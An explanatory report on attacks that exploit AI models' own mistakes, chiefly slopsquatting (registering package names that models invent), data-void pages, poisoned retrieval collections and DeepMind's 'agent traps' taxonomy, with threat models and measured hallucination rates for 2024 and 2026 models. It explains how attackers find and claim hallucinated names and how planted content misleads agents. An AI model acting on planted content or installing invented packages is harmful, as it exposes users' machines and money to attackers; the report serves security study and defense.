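# Attacks that change a model's surroundings so that it errs on its own

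## What it means to attack a model through its surroundings

Language models make mistakes that nobody has provoked, such as naming software that does not exist or repeating a false claim from the only page a search returned. An attacker can exploit such a mistake by changing the model's surroundings, without altering the model or sending it instructions. The surroundings are everything outside the model and the user's request that the model reads, names or acts on, such as web pages, shop listings, files and public software repositories.

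In the simplest case, a programmer asks a chatbot for a short program. The chatbot writes it and adds a command to install a helper package, whose name sounds plausible but is made up. Normally the installation would fail and do little harm. But in this case an attacker has noticed that models tend to invent this name, and has registered a package under it that contains malicious code. The installation succeeds, and the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer. The request was not hostile, and the model would have made the same error without the attacker.

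A package is a reusable piece of software, and a registry is the public store from which people install it by name. PyPI is the registry for the programming language Python, and npm is the one for JavaScript. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) divides the chain above into six steps and points out how little the attacker needs. Anyone with an email address can upload to either registry, and neither reviews a first upload. The attacker never deals with the victim or the company behind the model. The only expense is finding out which names models invent, and Churilov estimates that a sweep about the size of the study's would cost $1,160 in model usage fees.

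Hallucination is the usual term for output that refers to something that doesn't exist or states something false. An invented reference in an essay is a false statement that a reader may or may not check, but an invented package name in code works as an installation request, which the programmer's software carries out if it can. The risk grows when the model is an agent, meaning that it uses tools to do things like browse, install software or buy things. An agent may run the installation command itself, without any person reading the name first.

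Many chatbots also look things up before they answer. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes how this usually works on the web. The model turns the user's question into search queries and gets back a list of pages. The system ranks the pages and selects some, sometimes over several rounds, and the model writes its answer from those. The answer may use a page with or without linking to it, link to a page without using its content, or leave the page out entirely. The user sees the answer but very little of the list of pages behind it.

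Developers look for weaknesses in all of this by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail. A red team that sends a model hostile requests may miss a failure that requires only an ordinary request and one entry in a registry.

### Commands and facts

The best-known attack through material that a model reads is indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for commands that an attacker places in text that an application is likely to retrieve and pass to its model. The attack works because the model receives both the retrieved text and the user's request as language, and may treat a sentence in the retrieved text as an order. The paper compares processing untrusted text to running untrusted code.

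*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses from a CV. The request is trusted, but the CV is untrusted because it comes from outside. A candidate who adds a sentence to the CV ordering the model to rate them best is carrying out a prompt injection.

Suppose that another candidate claims a doctorate that no university awarded, in a CV that contains no commands. The model summarises the CV as the employer wanted, and the summary is wrong because the CV is wrong. Both candidates tampered with the model's surroundings, and in both cases the danger comes through unchecked third-party sources, as *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes for prompt injection. This report covers attacks like the second candidate's, in which the attacker supplies a claim, a name or an object instead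 of a command, and the model fails through its own error or credulity.

The distinction affects which defenses work. A filter that searches incoming text for instructions could catch the first CV but not the second, which contains none. For the same reason, training a model to ignore instructions from strangers wouldn't help much against the second CV.

The line between planting false facts and planting commands blurs in places. Software documentation is full of imperatives, so a planted guide that tells readers to install a malicious package looks much like an honest one. Such a guide probably belongs with false facts because it would mislead a human reader in the same way, whereas an order to disregard the user's request makes sense only if a machine is reading. Some attacks also use both in sequence. Greshake and colleagues note that attackers could use search engine optimisation, the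 craft of getting a page to rank highly, to promote pages that carry injected commands. The attacker first makes the page look relevant so that the model retrieves it, and the command then takes effect. The same paper also describes the reverse order, in which an injected command makes a model recommend a scam website as trustworthy.

### Errors of recall and errors of trust

The programmer's chatbot made an error of recall. It made up a name from what it had learned in training, and an attacker owned that name. No source had misled it. The employer's model made an error of trust, because it accepted planted information as true. An agent that picks a fake shop from a list of otherwise real ones also makes an error of trust, even if it never states anything false.

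An attacker who exploits recall has to predict a name the model will invent and claim it before the victim asks. Exploiting trust requires getting planted material into the few things the model looks at, and making it good enough for the model to repeat or choose.

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, give a formal account that fits errors of trust well. They write an agent as a function A that takes a query q and a state of the environment e, and returns a response A(q, e). The environment consists of what the agent's tools return: search results, database records and the like. The attacker controls a transformation τ that turns the true environment into a false one, and the attack works when

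A(q, τ(e)) ≠ A(q, e),

that is, when the same query gets a different response because the surroundings have changed. The attacker in this account cannot see or alter the model's weights, its internal state or the standing instructions from its developer. The agent, for its part, has no independent channel through which it could check what a tool returns. It can look for inconsistencies or express doubt, and Zhan and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents did detect inconsistencies when a prompt told them to look. They argue that training mostly discourages a model from pushing back on what it is shown.

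This definition covers injected commands as well as falsehoods, since either can change the response. It also covers false trails. Zhan and colleagues built networks of fake academic papers that cite one another in circles, and an agent that follows the references can use up its allotted steps there without ever adopting a false belief. But the definition leaves out the simple package case. A chatbot that looks nothing up writes the same installation command whether or not anyone has registered the invented name, so its response is identical in both worlds. Registering the name changes only what happens when somebody runs the command. An examiner who sees only the chatbot's text can tell that the name is wrong if it is still unregistered, but not whether the mistake is harmless.

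The standard remedy for hallucination is to make the model consult outside sources. Deferring to those sources reduces invention, but it also exposes the model to whatever an attacker has put in them. Zhan and colleagues call this trade-off a "Grounding Paradox". It doesn't follow that models should stop looking things up, because a model that consults nothing still makes errors of recall and has no way of noticing them.

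One kind of mistake can also lead to the other. A careful agent might check that a package exists before installing it, which catches an invented name only if nobody has registered it. Once an attacker registers the name, the check passes and makes the agent's mistake seem correct. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes detectors that rely on this test alone as structurally blind to names that an attacker has already taken.

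### Where the idea comes from

This kind of attack predates language models. Typosquatting, which means registering a name one or two keystrokes away from a real one to catch people's typing errors, is more than a decade older than code-writing models, according to Churilov. Hillah and colleagues credit Tschacher with first measuring it across several package registries, and treat it as the direct ancestor of the attack on invented names. In both attacks, the attacker bets on a predictable mistake.

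In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan published a variant called dependency confusion, which works even if nobody mistypes a name. A dependency is a package that other software needs in order to run. Companies keep some packages in private registries under internal names. Birsan found such names in files that companies had exposed by accident, and registered them on public registries with very high version numbers. Many installers checked both registries and took the higher version. This predictable error in choosing between two sources made the companies' own machines fetch Birsan's packages. He reached more than 35 companies this way, including Apple and Microsoft, and earned over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the flaw.

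When a language model suggests the package name, the model can make the error instead of the user. Bar Lanyado had shown, using an empty package called huggingface-cli, that people would install packages whose names models had invented. Attacks that exploit this had no settled name until April 2025, when Seth Larson, the security developer in residence at the Python Software Foundation, coined "slopsquatting" from "AI slop", a rude term for low-grade machine output, and "typosquatting". Andrew Nesbitt, who had been discussing with Larson what the registries' logs of failed requests might reveal, spread the term on the social network Mastodon.

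Errors of trust have their own history, much of it in web search. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) described search terms for which relevant material is scarce, missing or deeply problematic. A search engine tends to return poor material for such terms because there is nothing better. The paper's mildest example is a Texas town of roughly 500 people, about which the web held mainly automatically generated pages. Anyone who published a page containing the town's name could have reached the first page of results with modest effort, and on Bing fewer than 3% of queries led a user beyond that page.

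The gap can also open suddenly, as it did in November 2017 when a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, a place that hardly anyone had searched for before. People who wanted to blame the attack on the left-wing Antifa movement promoted that claim on Twitter and Reddit, and within hours it had reached the first page of search results. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search pages cut off the attribution. Manipulators don't have to wait for news, either. Golebiewski and boyd describe how they plant a phrase on talk radio or in a Wikipedia entry and leave curious people to look it up.

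Guerra and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots that search the web and found that a single page the attacker controls can be enough. They suspect that the chatbot makes the problem worse. When there is a data void, a page of search results at least looks bare or odd, with blogs and fringe forums where one would expect reputable sources. A chatbot's fluent answer hides most of these signs.

The other precedent for these attacks comes from research on cars. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, researchers at Google DeepMind draw on it for their list of "AI agent traps", comparing an agent's need for protection against manipulated surroundings to a self-driving car's need to reject manipulated road signs. Several teams have tried such signs on real vehicles. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) used a drone-mounted projector to project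 a speed sign into the path of a car fitted with Mobileye, a camera system that reads signs and warns the driver. The display showed 90 km/h on a city road with a limit of 30. In their other tests, a tenth of a second of projection was enough to fool the system, and it read a sign for 71, a limit that no road has, as 70. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) later hid a road sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard for a fraction of a second, which made a Tesla on autopilot stop in the middle of the road.

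Researchers at the security firm McAfee used about two inches of black tape to lengthen the middle stroke of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and the cameras of two 2016 Teslas read it as 85. With the cruise control set to take its speed from the sign, the car began to accelerate, and the testers braked well before it reached 85. The effect seemed to occur only when the driver first switched the cruise control on. A newer version of the camera did not misread the altered sign in what McAfee called very limited testing, and the company described the work as highly academic.

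Later measurements support that caution, at least for one family of attacks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four commercial car models against published attacks that use printed patches to hide signs from a camera. Of 30 combinations of method, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was under 7%, compared with an average of 52% in the original papers, though one of the attacks that worked did so every time. One likely reason for the low rate is that commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a real sign must therefore keep the camera from detecting it even once. The same memory helps an attacker who plants a false sign, since a single detection is enough.

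## Threat models: what the attacker controls and which errors can be exploited

A threat model sets out what an attacker can and can't do, and how the victim is likely to behave. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) describes a weak attacker who exploits package names invented by code-writing models. The attacker can use the same models as everyone else but can't retrain or alter them. The attacker collects invented names, for example by checking the models' output against the registry, and publishes packages under those names. The victims trust the model to name only real packages, and they install what it suggests without checking it well enough.

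Churilov adopts this threat model and describes the ability to register packages as the only power the attacker needs. That slightly overstates it, because the attacker must also query models to find the names, but any customer can do that. The attacker gets no help from the model's maker, has no access to the victims' computers, and has only public access to the registry.

The attacker acts only in the first two of Churilov's six steps, finding the invented names and registering packages under them. The attacker then waits for a developer to ask a similar question of the same model or a related one.

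Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, set similar limits. Their attacker can't tamper with training data, inject prompts into applications or change the answers that victims receive. But the attacker can register user accounts and web domains as well as packages, and so can exploit more kinds of error. Besides packages, models make up web addresses for scripts that a program should load, GitHub accounts, and plugins for the automated services that build and test software. They also sometimes name a nonexistent version of a real plugin, which is harder to claim because the attacker has to get a change into somebody else's project.

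An attacker can exploit a model's recommendation of an address that its owner has left, as well as one that never existed. When the owner of a GitHub account renames it, GitHub forwards visitors from the old name to the new one, but anyone can then register the old name and break the forwarding. A model that learned the old address in training may still recommend it, and Li and Gao count this among the errors an attacker can exploit. They also count real components with known security holes, but an attacker can exploit those without placing anything in the model's surroundings, so they are a different problem.

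The attacker's assumed powers vary more for errors of trust. Zhan and colleagues assume an attacker who can rewrite whatever the agent's tools return. That is a lot to assume on the open web, where an attacker's page usually competes with other people's. Guerra and colleagues assume only that the attacker controls a single page on a subject that hardly anyone else has written about.

### Four conditions for a working attack

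These threat models give the attacker different powers, but all of them require the same four conditions. The model's error must recur, and the attacker must be able to occupy the place the error points to. The output must then lead to an action, such as an installation or a purchase, and nothing may stop that action before it happens.

If a chatbot invents a package name for one programmer and never produces it again, an attacker who then registers the name gets no second victim. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) say in *Package Hallucinations* that one-off errors would pose only a limited threat, and that the danger comes from names that return when someone repeats the question. In practice a name probably has to return for differently worded questions too, since the attacker can't see what the victims ask. Recurrence matters less to an attacker with one valuable target, such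 as a particular company's agent, because a single error at the right moment would be enough.

An attacker can't exploit an invented name, even one that recurs, if no outsider can register it. On npm, an organisation can own a prefix, and only the owner can publish packages under it. Churilov found four names that all five tested models invented under the prefix of Ember, a web framework. Ember ships these modules only inside its main package, so a programmer who tries to install them separately gets an error and nothing worse. Li and Gao describe a similar case on the web, in which a model gives the address of a missing file on a domain that still has an owner. The program may break, but an outsider can't put a malicious file at that address.

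The attack also fails if the programmer closes the chat without running anything. How much the victim has to do depends on the component. A package usually needs an installation command, but a web page loads a script directly from the address it gives, and a build service downloads and runs a plugin whenever it starts a job that names it. Spracklen and colleagues regard an installation command in the model's answer as the most dangerous form of package hallucination, because the user only has to run it.

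Even if a programmer runs the command, the installation will fail if the employer allows only packages from a vetted internal collection, because the invented name isn't in that collection, although it now exists in the public registry. Spracklen and colleagues call such collections a great practice, but only as good as the methods used to vet the packages. Reading about the package is a weaker check, since an attacker can write convincing documentation and set up a legitimate-looking project page.

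A rough formula shows how the conditions combine. If N people ask questions that could lead a model to one particular invented name, the expected number of victims is

N × p × r × a × (1 − c).

Here p is the probability that the model produces the name, and r is 1 if the attacker can register it and 0 otherwise. The user or agent tries to act on the output with probability a, and a check stops them with probability c. If p, r or a is 0, or if c is 1, there are no victims.

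A small p does not protect users if N is large enough. Spracklen and colleagues calculate that at tens of millions of code completions a day, an error rate of a fraction of a percent would produce tens of thousands of invented packages. One attacker can exploit only some of these, because the inventions are spread over many names and the attacker profits only from the names they have registered. How often the model repeats a particular name therefore matters more to the attacker than its overall error rate. The factors also depend on one another. If the only check is whether the package exists, c is close to 1 before the attacker registers the name and drops to 0 afterwards.

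Similar conditions apply to an agent that buys from a fake shop. The agent has to find the shop and choose it more than once, or at least once for a large sum. The attacker has to get the shop listed somewhere the agent looks. The action is the payment, and the check is whatever verifies the seller before the money leaves. Most of the attacker's difficulty is in meeting the first two conditions, because a fake shop has to compete with real shops for the agent's choice, while a name that doesn't exist has no competitors.

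### Traps for agents

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, SSRN, 2026) is the broadest attempt to map these attacks. It defines a trap as content that someone places in a web page or other digital resource to misdirect or exploit an agent, and sorts traps into six classes by the part of the agent's operation they target. The table divides each class further by whether the traps need to give the agent a command.

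| Class and target | Traps that carry commands | Traps that need none |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection (perception) | Orders hidden in a page's code, in media files or in formatting, or shown only to agents | None described |
| Semantic manipulation (reasoning) | Harmful orders that pose as a security test or a lesson, to get past a checking model | Slanted wording; stories about a model's personality that it later reads and acts out |
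| Cognitive state (memory and learning) | Search components altered to return documents that contain orders | False statements in a document collection; harmless-looking entries in an agent's memory; corrupted examples or feedback |
| Behavioural control (action) | Text that overrides safety training; orders to leak data or start new agents | None described |
| Systemic (groups of agents) | Orders split into fragments that agents put back together | Signals that make many agents act at once, set off chain reactions or help them collude; crowds of fake agents |
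| Human-in-the-loop (the human overseer) | Hidden orders that make an agent pass harmful advice to its user | None described |

Franklin and colleagues partly separate attacks that give an agent commands from those that don't. They describe semantic manipulation as corrupting an agent's reasoning without overt commands, and behavioural control as using explicit ones. But some of their classes contain both kinds of attack. For example, they count as semantic manipulation both a page that repeatedly calls a product the industry standard, which gives no order, and a page that presents a phishing attempt as a security exercise, which does.

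Poisoned knowledge bases are the clearest case of an attack without commands. Many systems retrieve passages from a collection of documents before answering a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the collection contains fabricated statements, the model may treat them as facts. Franklin and colleagues cite work in which adding a handful of optimised documents to a large collection reliably changed the answers to chosen questions. The attacker can publish such documents on websites that the collection draws from, or upload them to a company's shared wiki. Uploading to the wiki normally requires some access to the company, so it assumes a stronger attacker than the one who registers package names.

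Systemic traps exploit the possibility that many agents will respond to the same signal in the same way. In one of the paper's scenarios, a fabricated financial report causes trading agents to sell en masse. No agent disobeys its owner, and selling would be sensible if the report were true. The harm comes from many agents selling together, each reacting to the falling prices that the others cause.

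The paper calls the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes "more theoretical" than content injection or behavioural control. But Franklin wrote on X, according to The Decoder, that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has a documented proof of concept. The paper's wording seems closer to the evidence it cites. Much of the support for systemic traps comes from older systems, such as the trading algorithms that amplified the 2010 stock market "Flash Crash" and navigation apps that fake users fed false traffic reports to steer drivers into a bottleneck. Some of the evidence is direct, including an experiment in which fake agents pushed a group of other agents towards a wrong answer, but the paper describes the trap that splits an order into fragments as more hypothetical. For attacks on the human overseer, its main example is an incident report on an attack that depended on prompt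 injection, in which hidden text made summarising tools repeat ransomware commands as if they were repair instructions.

Invented package names don't fit easily into any of the six classes, because a trap is content that an agent takes in, and a model can invent a package name before it reads any outside content. The framework is therefore more useful for errors in which a model wrongly trusts what it reads than for errors in which it recalls something incorrectly.

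### Names in the catalogues

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit keeps up to date, includes attacks that exploit errors of recall. Two techniques in version 2026.07 match the first two steps of Churilov's chain. In *Discover LLM Hallucinations*, the attacker prompts models and notes which of the things they name do not exist. According to the definition, different models have produced the same hallucinations, so an attack developed by studying one model may also work against users of another. In *Publish Hallucinated Entities*, the attacker creates the missing thing and controls it. Both definitions cover web addresses, company names and email addresses as well as software packages. Neither requires the attacker to send the victim's model an instruction.

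PromptRiskDB, a separate site that reproduces ATLAS data, lists the publishing technique under "Resource Development", MITRE's heading for creating, buying or stealing what an attack will need. A package or domain fits that description well. The site lists the search for hallucinations under "Discovery", which fits less well because MITRE describes discovery as learning about a target's systems and internal network, often after a break-in, while this attacker may only be asking a public chatbot for code.

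ATLAS gives both techniques the maturity label "demonstrated". It also uses the labels "feasible" and "realized", so "demonstrated" presumably means that researchers have shown the technique to work but MITRE has not recorded it in a real attack. The linked case study, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *ChatGPT Package Hallucination*, is also an exercise, with the security firms Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security named as the actors.

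The same data link no defenses to the publishing technique, but PromptRiskDB's *Discover LLM Hallucinations* lists four for the search that precedes it. This may be because a model's developer has some control over how people query the model, but none over what strangers upload to a registry. With none listed for publishing, a security team using the catalogue entry gets little help with the step that makes the error dangerous, although a vetted internal collection would block many of these packages.

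Other bodies classify the problem by the model's error instead of the attacker's actions. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, places "hallucinated package squatting" under confabulation in its requirements for AI systems. It prefers that term because it considers confabulation almost always unwanted, while hallucination can be a useful feature of probabilistic systems. It also quotes a document in which NIST, the American standards institute, records the objection that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to machines. The choice of heading matters because a team that treats the problem as one of accuracy will probably try to make the model invent fewer names, whereas ATLAS draws attention to the person who registers them.

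### When an agent acts on the error

If a person receives the invented name, two of the four conditions remain uncertain, because the person may never install the package or may notice something odd first. An agent that installs software by itself removes both uncertainties, unless someone has built in another check. The damage may also be greater. MITRE notes in ATLAS that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts, which makes them valuable to an intruder trying to move further through a company's systems.

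On the other hand, agents may make the error less often. Spracklen and colleagues say that retrieval and agentic models have significantly reduced hallucinations but not eliminated them. Churilov left agents out of the study, noting that retrieval could eliminate their hallucinations. A chatbot's rate of invented names is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent will install one. An agent may catch more of its mistakes by looking things up, but it may also act on the rest faster than a person would.

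Agents that share a model are likely to share its mistakes. Franklin and colleagues expect agents with similar training or underlying models to respond to the same signal in highly correlated ways, so a planted page that fools one of them may fool many at about the same time. An agent that saves a false statement from the page to memory may also act on it in later sessions. If several users share that memory, the statement may mislead people who never visited the page.

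Asking a person to approve the agent's actions restores a check, but it may be weak. Franklin and colleagues warn that reviewers can tire of approving requests, and that people tend to trust what an automated system tells them. A reviewer also may not see what the agent saw, because a website can recognise agents and show them a different page from the one it shows people. The paper describes this as a way to hide commands, but an attacker could also use it to show agents a false price or a false claim about a seller.

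The law does not yet adequately address these attacks. Franklin and colleagues want regulation to distinguish content that an agent misunderstands from traps built to exploit it. A hallucinated name that an attacker has registered falls between the two, because the model makes the mistake unaided but the attacker has prepared for it. Franklin and colleagues also consider it an open question who is liable if a compromised agent commits a financial crime, whether the agent's operator, the model's provider, or the owner of the website that misled the agent.

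## How often models invent software package names

The most often quoted figures come from 2024. Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked whether the packages they named existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. Together the models invented 205,474 distinct names. The models were already old when Spracklen and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The commercial ones were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and the team lacked the funds to test more.

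Half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. For the other half, Spracklen and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of popular packages and had it write a programming task from each one. They couldn't tell which packages the generated code needed from the code alone, because programs load modules, and a module's name may differ from its package's name. So they collected names from any installation commands in the models' output, and also asked the model that wrote the code which packages were needed, once by showing it the code and once by showing it the original task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from January 2024 lists of PyPI and npm packages. They call their rates a lower bound because attackers may already have registered some invented names by then, and the count misses those.

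The method could also overstate how often models invent packages. A model that has to produce a list may name packages that it would never have used in a program, and when the team showed a model the original task, their instructions required the answer to begin with a package name. The installation commands offer a rough check, because the models wrote them unprompted. In Python, between 3.8% and 5.6% of the packages in the GPT models' commands did not exist, which is almost exactly their overall rate. But 12 of the 13 open models had a lower rate in their commands than overall. For CodeLlama 7B, the rate was 16% in commands and 26% overall. The 21.7% average for open models therefore probably overstates the share of nonexistent packages among those they told people to install.

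Randomness only partly explains why models invent package names. Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, increased the rate of invented names, and at the highest settings the open models named more invented packages than real ones. But restricting the models to their more probable words also raised the rate slightly. This suggests that an invented name is often the model's most probable output.

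### Which names come back, and what they look like

An attacker needs names that recur, so Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%, so the probability that a given prompt produces a particular invented name tends to be either very high or very low. The researchers tested only Python and four models, and they repeated each prompt word for word. Real users word their questions differently, so a name probably recurs less reliably for them.

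Most of the distinct invented names (81%) came from only one model, even though the 16 models included several versions each of GPT, CodeLlama and DeepSeek.

Spracklen and colleagues found that few invented Python package names were slight misspellings of real ones, which attackers could guess without querying a model, as typosquatters do. They compared 76,489 invented names with the nearest real package using the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into another. The distance was one or two for 13.4% of the names, three to five for 37.9%, and six or more for 48.6%. The blog post *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) reports that 38% of the invented names were similar to real ones. This appears to be the middle group, which Spracklen and colleagues describe as names that perhaps share a root or concept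 with a real one but still differ significantly.

Some of the invented names belong to real packages in another programming language. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% belong to JavaScript packages on npm, while the registries of eight other languages together account for 0.8%. Few of the invented names came from packages that had once existed and then disappeared, though the team had expected many to. They found 12,871 packages that had vanished from PyPI, and only 133 of them turned up among the invented names.

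### The same prompts on models from 2026

In April 2026 Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models and collected 199,840 answers, one from each model per prompt, with five missing. For the fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, Churilov checked the names against the live registries, and the results replace all numbers in the earlier versions. Churilov counts a name as absent only if two separate lookups both fail to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If a package exists, its creation date shows whether it was there when the model named it.

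Churilov reports two rates:

share of mentions = mentions of invented packages ÷ all mentions of packages

share of generations = answers with at least one invented package ÷ all answers

The share of package mentions that are invented measures how reliable each name is, and the share of generations that contain an invented name is how often someone who asks for code gets one.

| Model | Share of mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Share of generations | Refusals |
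|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages by share of mentions but the lowest by share of generations, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts (last column). Those answers mention no packages, so they don't affect the first rate, but they count among "all answers" in the second. About 860 of the model's 39,969 answers (2.15%) contained an invented package. Without the unusable answers, the rate is about 3.1% of the remaining 27,400, and the model drops from best to third, behind Claude Haiku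 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The rest of the difference comes from how many packages each model names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 names roughly one per usable answer and GPT-5.4-mini about 0.7, so each answer from Sonnet has more chances to contain a mistake.

Neither ranking suits every purpose. A user who gets no code from GPT-5.4-mini still faces the risk if they ask again or try another model, so the share of mentions seems the better guide to how a model behaves when it writes code.

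Churilov concludes that leading models in 2026 invent package names about as often as the commercial models of 2024, noting that the lowest rate, 3.63%, is close to GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%. But the 3.59% is for Python alone, and GPT-4 Turbo's rate in JavaScript was 4.00%. In Python, the three GPT models of 2024 had rates of 3.6% to 5.8%, and the five newer models have rates of 4.4% to 6.0%. In JavaScript, the range fell from 4.0–8.7% to 1.7–2.9%. On these numbers, the leading models improved in JavaScript but not in Python. The comparison is loose, because Churilov took package names from installation commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list them.

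The evidence is clearer that the best open models have caught up with commercial ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with downloadable weights, invents package names at a rate within the commercial models' range. In 2024, open models invented them about four times as often as commercial models did.

Both studies also compare prompts about packages and questions that were popular in 2023 with prompts about older ones. In 2024 the more recent subjects led to about 10% more inventions, which Spracklen and colleagues attribute at least partly to the models' training data ending too early. But the newer models show the same pattern, though they presumably trained on plenty of material from 2023 and later. Their rates are 3.10% for recent Stack Overflow questions and 2.28% for older ones, and 5.44% and 4.79% for machine-written tasks. This is probably because people have written less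 about newer packages, even years later.

### How 1,394 errors became 1,098

Churilov's corrections show how much these rates depend on the counting. In the earlier versions of the paper, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 1,394 mentions of invented packages and a rate of 4.62%. In the fourth version it has 1,098 and a rate of 3.63%, although the answers are the same. The difference breaks down as follows:

1,394 − 189 − 51 − 44 − 11 − 1 = 1,098

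The 189 are import names. A Python programmer installs the image-processing package opencv-python under that name but loads it as "cv2". A model that writes "import cv2" has made no mistake, but simply comparing "cv2" with a list of packages may suggest that it has. The next 51 mentions were of packages that existed when the model named them but were missing from the 2025 lists Churilov first used. Another 44 were names that no registry would accept, for instance because they contain a space, so an attacker could not register them. The live checks were inconclusive for 11 mentions, and the last one was a variant spelling of a real package's name.

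These corrections make the measurement a fairer test of the model, but they may hide some of the danger. A user who runs a correct program without having installed the package it needs will see an error message that contains only the import name, and may try to install a package by that name. If an attacker has registered it, the user gets the attacker's package even though the model was right. Churilov partly allows for this by keeping any name that appears at least once in an installation command. The 51 existing packages raise a similar problem, since one of them could belong to an attacker who registered it because models tend to invent the name.

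Churilov's table of import names covers about 1,157 common ones, so the study still wrongly counts rarer mismatches as inventions. It may also miss some inventions, because it reads only the first package in each Python installation command and ignores several other ways of installing packages.

The modules in Python's standard library need no installation and therefore appear in no registry, so a count can mistake them for invented packages. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that this error can raise a model's measured rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov looked for the error in the earlier counts and found no cases. It is unclear how much it affected the 2024 figures, but those came largely from lists that the models had to produce, and a model may well list a standard module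 when the code needs no package.

The largest correction comes from Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*. They built a tool that has a small model write code, checks the package names, and makes the model try again if any look invented. The first version gave up on 55 of 70 prompts, or 79%, partly because it mistook words such as "github" in the English text around the code for packages. After Raj and Sahu fixed this and added a table of import names, the tool gave up on 30% of a set of 60 prompts, and later on 28.7% of a set of 300. The prompt sets overlapped but were not identical, and Raj and Sahu also fixed a software mismatch along the way. Even so, the tool's own errors probably caused most of the original 79%.

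Some publications still cite numbers that Churilov has since replaced. *Slopsquatting Is Not Over* (2026), a July article from the security vendor Secure.com, reports that all five models invented the same 127 names and that 53 of these were still available to register. An October conference abstract from OpenSSF (2026) still gives the old rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. The current number of shared names is 104. Churilov could not reproduce the 127 from the stored data, which yield 139 names under the old method, 26 of them only from correct import statements. The 53 matches the sum of 41 Python names that PyPI's security team considered available to register and 12 npm names that passed a review by the security firm Socket. Because the Python part of the list has changed since then, Churilov gives no new figure for how many names are available.

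### Names that all five models invent

Of the 104 shared names, 88 are for Python and 16 for JavaScript. They make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names in the study but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions, or about 42%. This helps an attacker, who could reach users of all five models by registering one name. Some names also recur across different questions, which the 2024 tests could not show because they repeated the same prompts. A typical shared name came up only about five times per model in nearly 40,000 prompts on all kinds of subjects.

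Churilov also compares the models in pairs using Jaccard similarity, the number of names that both models invent divided by the number that at least one of them invents. The average is 0.219. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini have the highest value, 0.342, with 344 names in common out of 1,005. These results don't show whether models' invented names overlap more than they did in 2024, because Spracklen and colleagues reported a different statistic for a larger and more varied set of models.

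Churilov suggests, but did not test, two reasons why models from different companies make the same mistakes. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its module name or an informal name, and models trained on the same web pages will repeat the same wrong names. Models may also extend a naming convention too far, as when they treated Ember's internal modules as separate packages. In either case, if one company corrects its own model, other companies' models will still make the same errors.

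The prompts may also explain some of the agreement between models. All five models answered the same questions, and some of the machine-written tasks tell the model which library to use. If a task gets that library's name wrong, every model that follows the task will repeat the error. This would fit the higher rates for machine-written tasks, although Churilov supposes that those rates arise because such tasks drift away from what the models saw in training. Checking how many of the 104 names appear in the prompts would help to distinguish the two explanations.

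Of the 104 shared names, 54 differ from a registered package's name by one character, and these 54 account for 1,571 of the 2,699 mentions. Allowing a difference of two characters raises the count to 81. The registries are now so crowded, with about 857,000 names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm, that an invented name can easily be close to a real one by chance. These counts are therefore weak evidence against the 2024 finding that most invented names are far from any real one, though they seem to contradict it.

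### Why Python and JavaScript changed places

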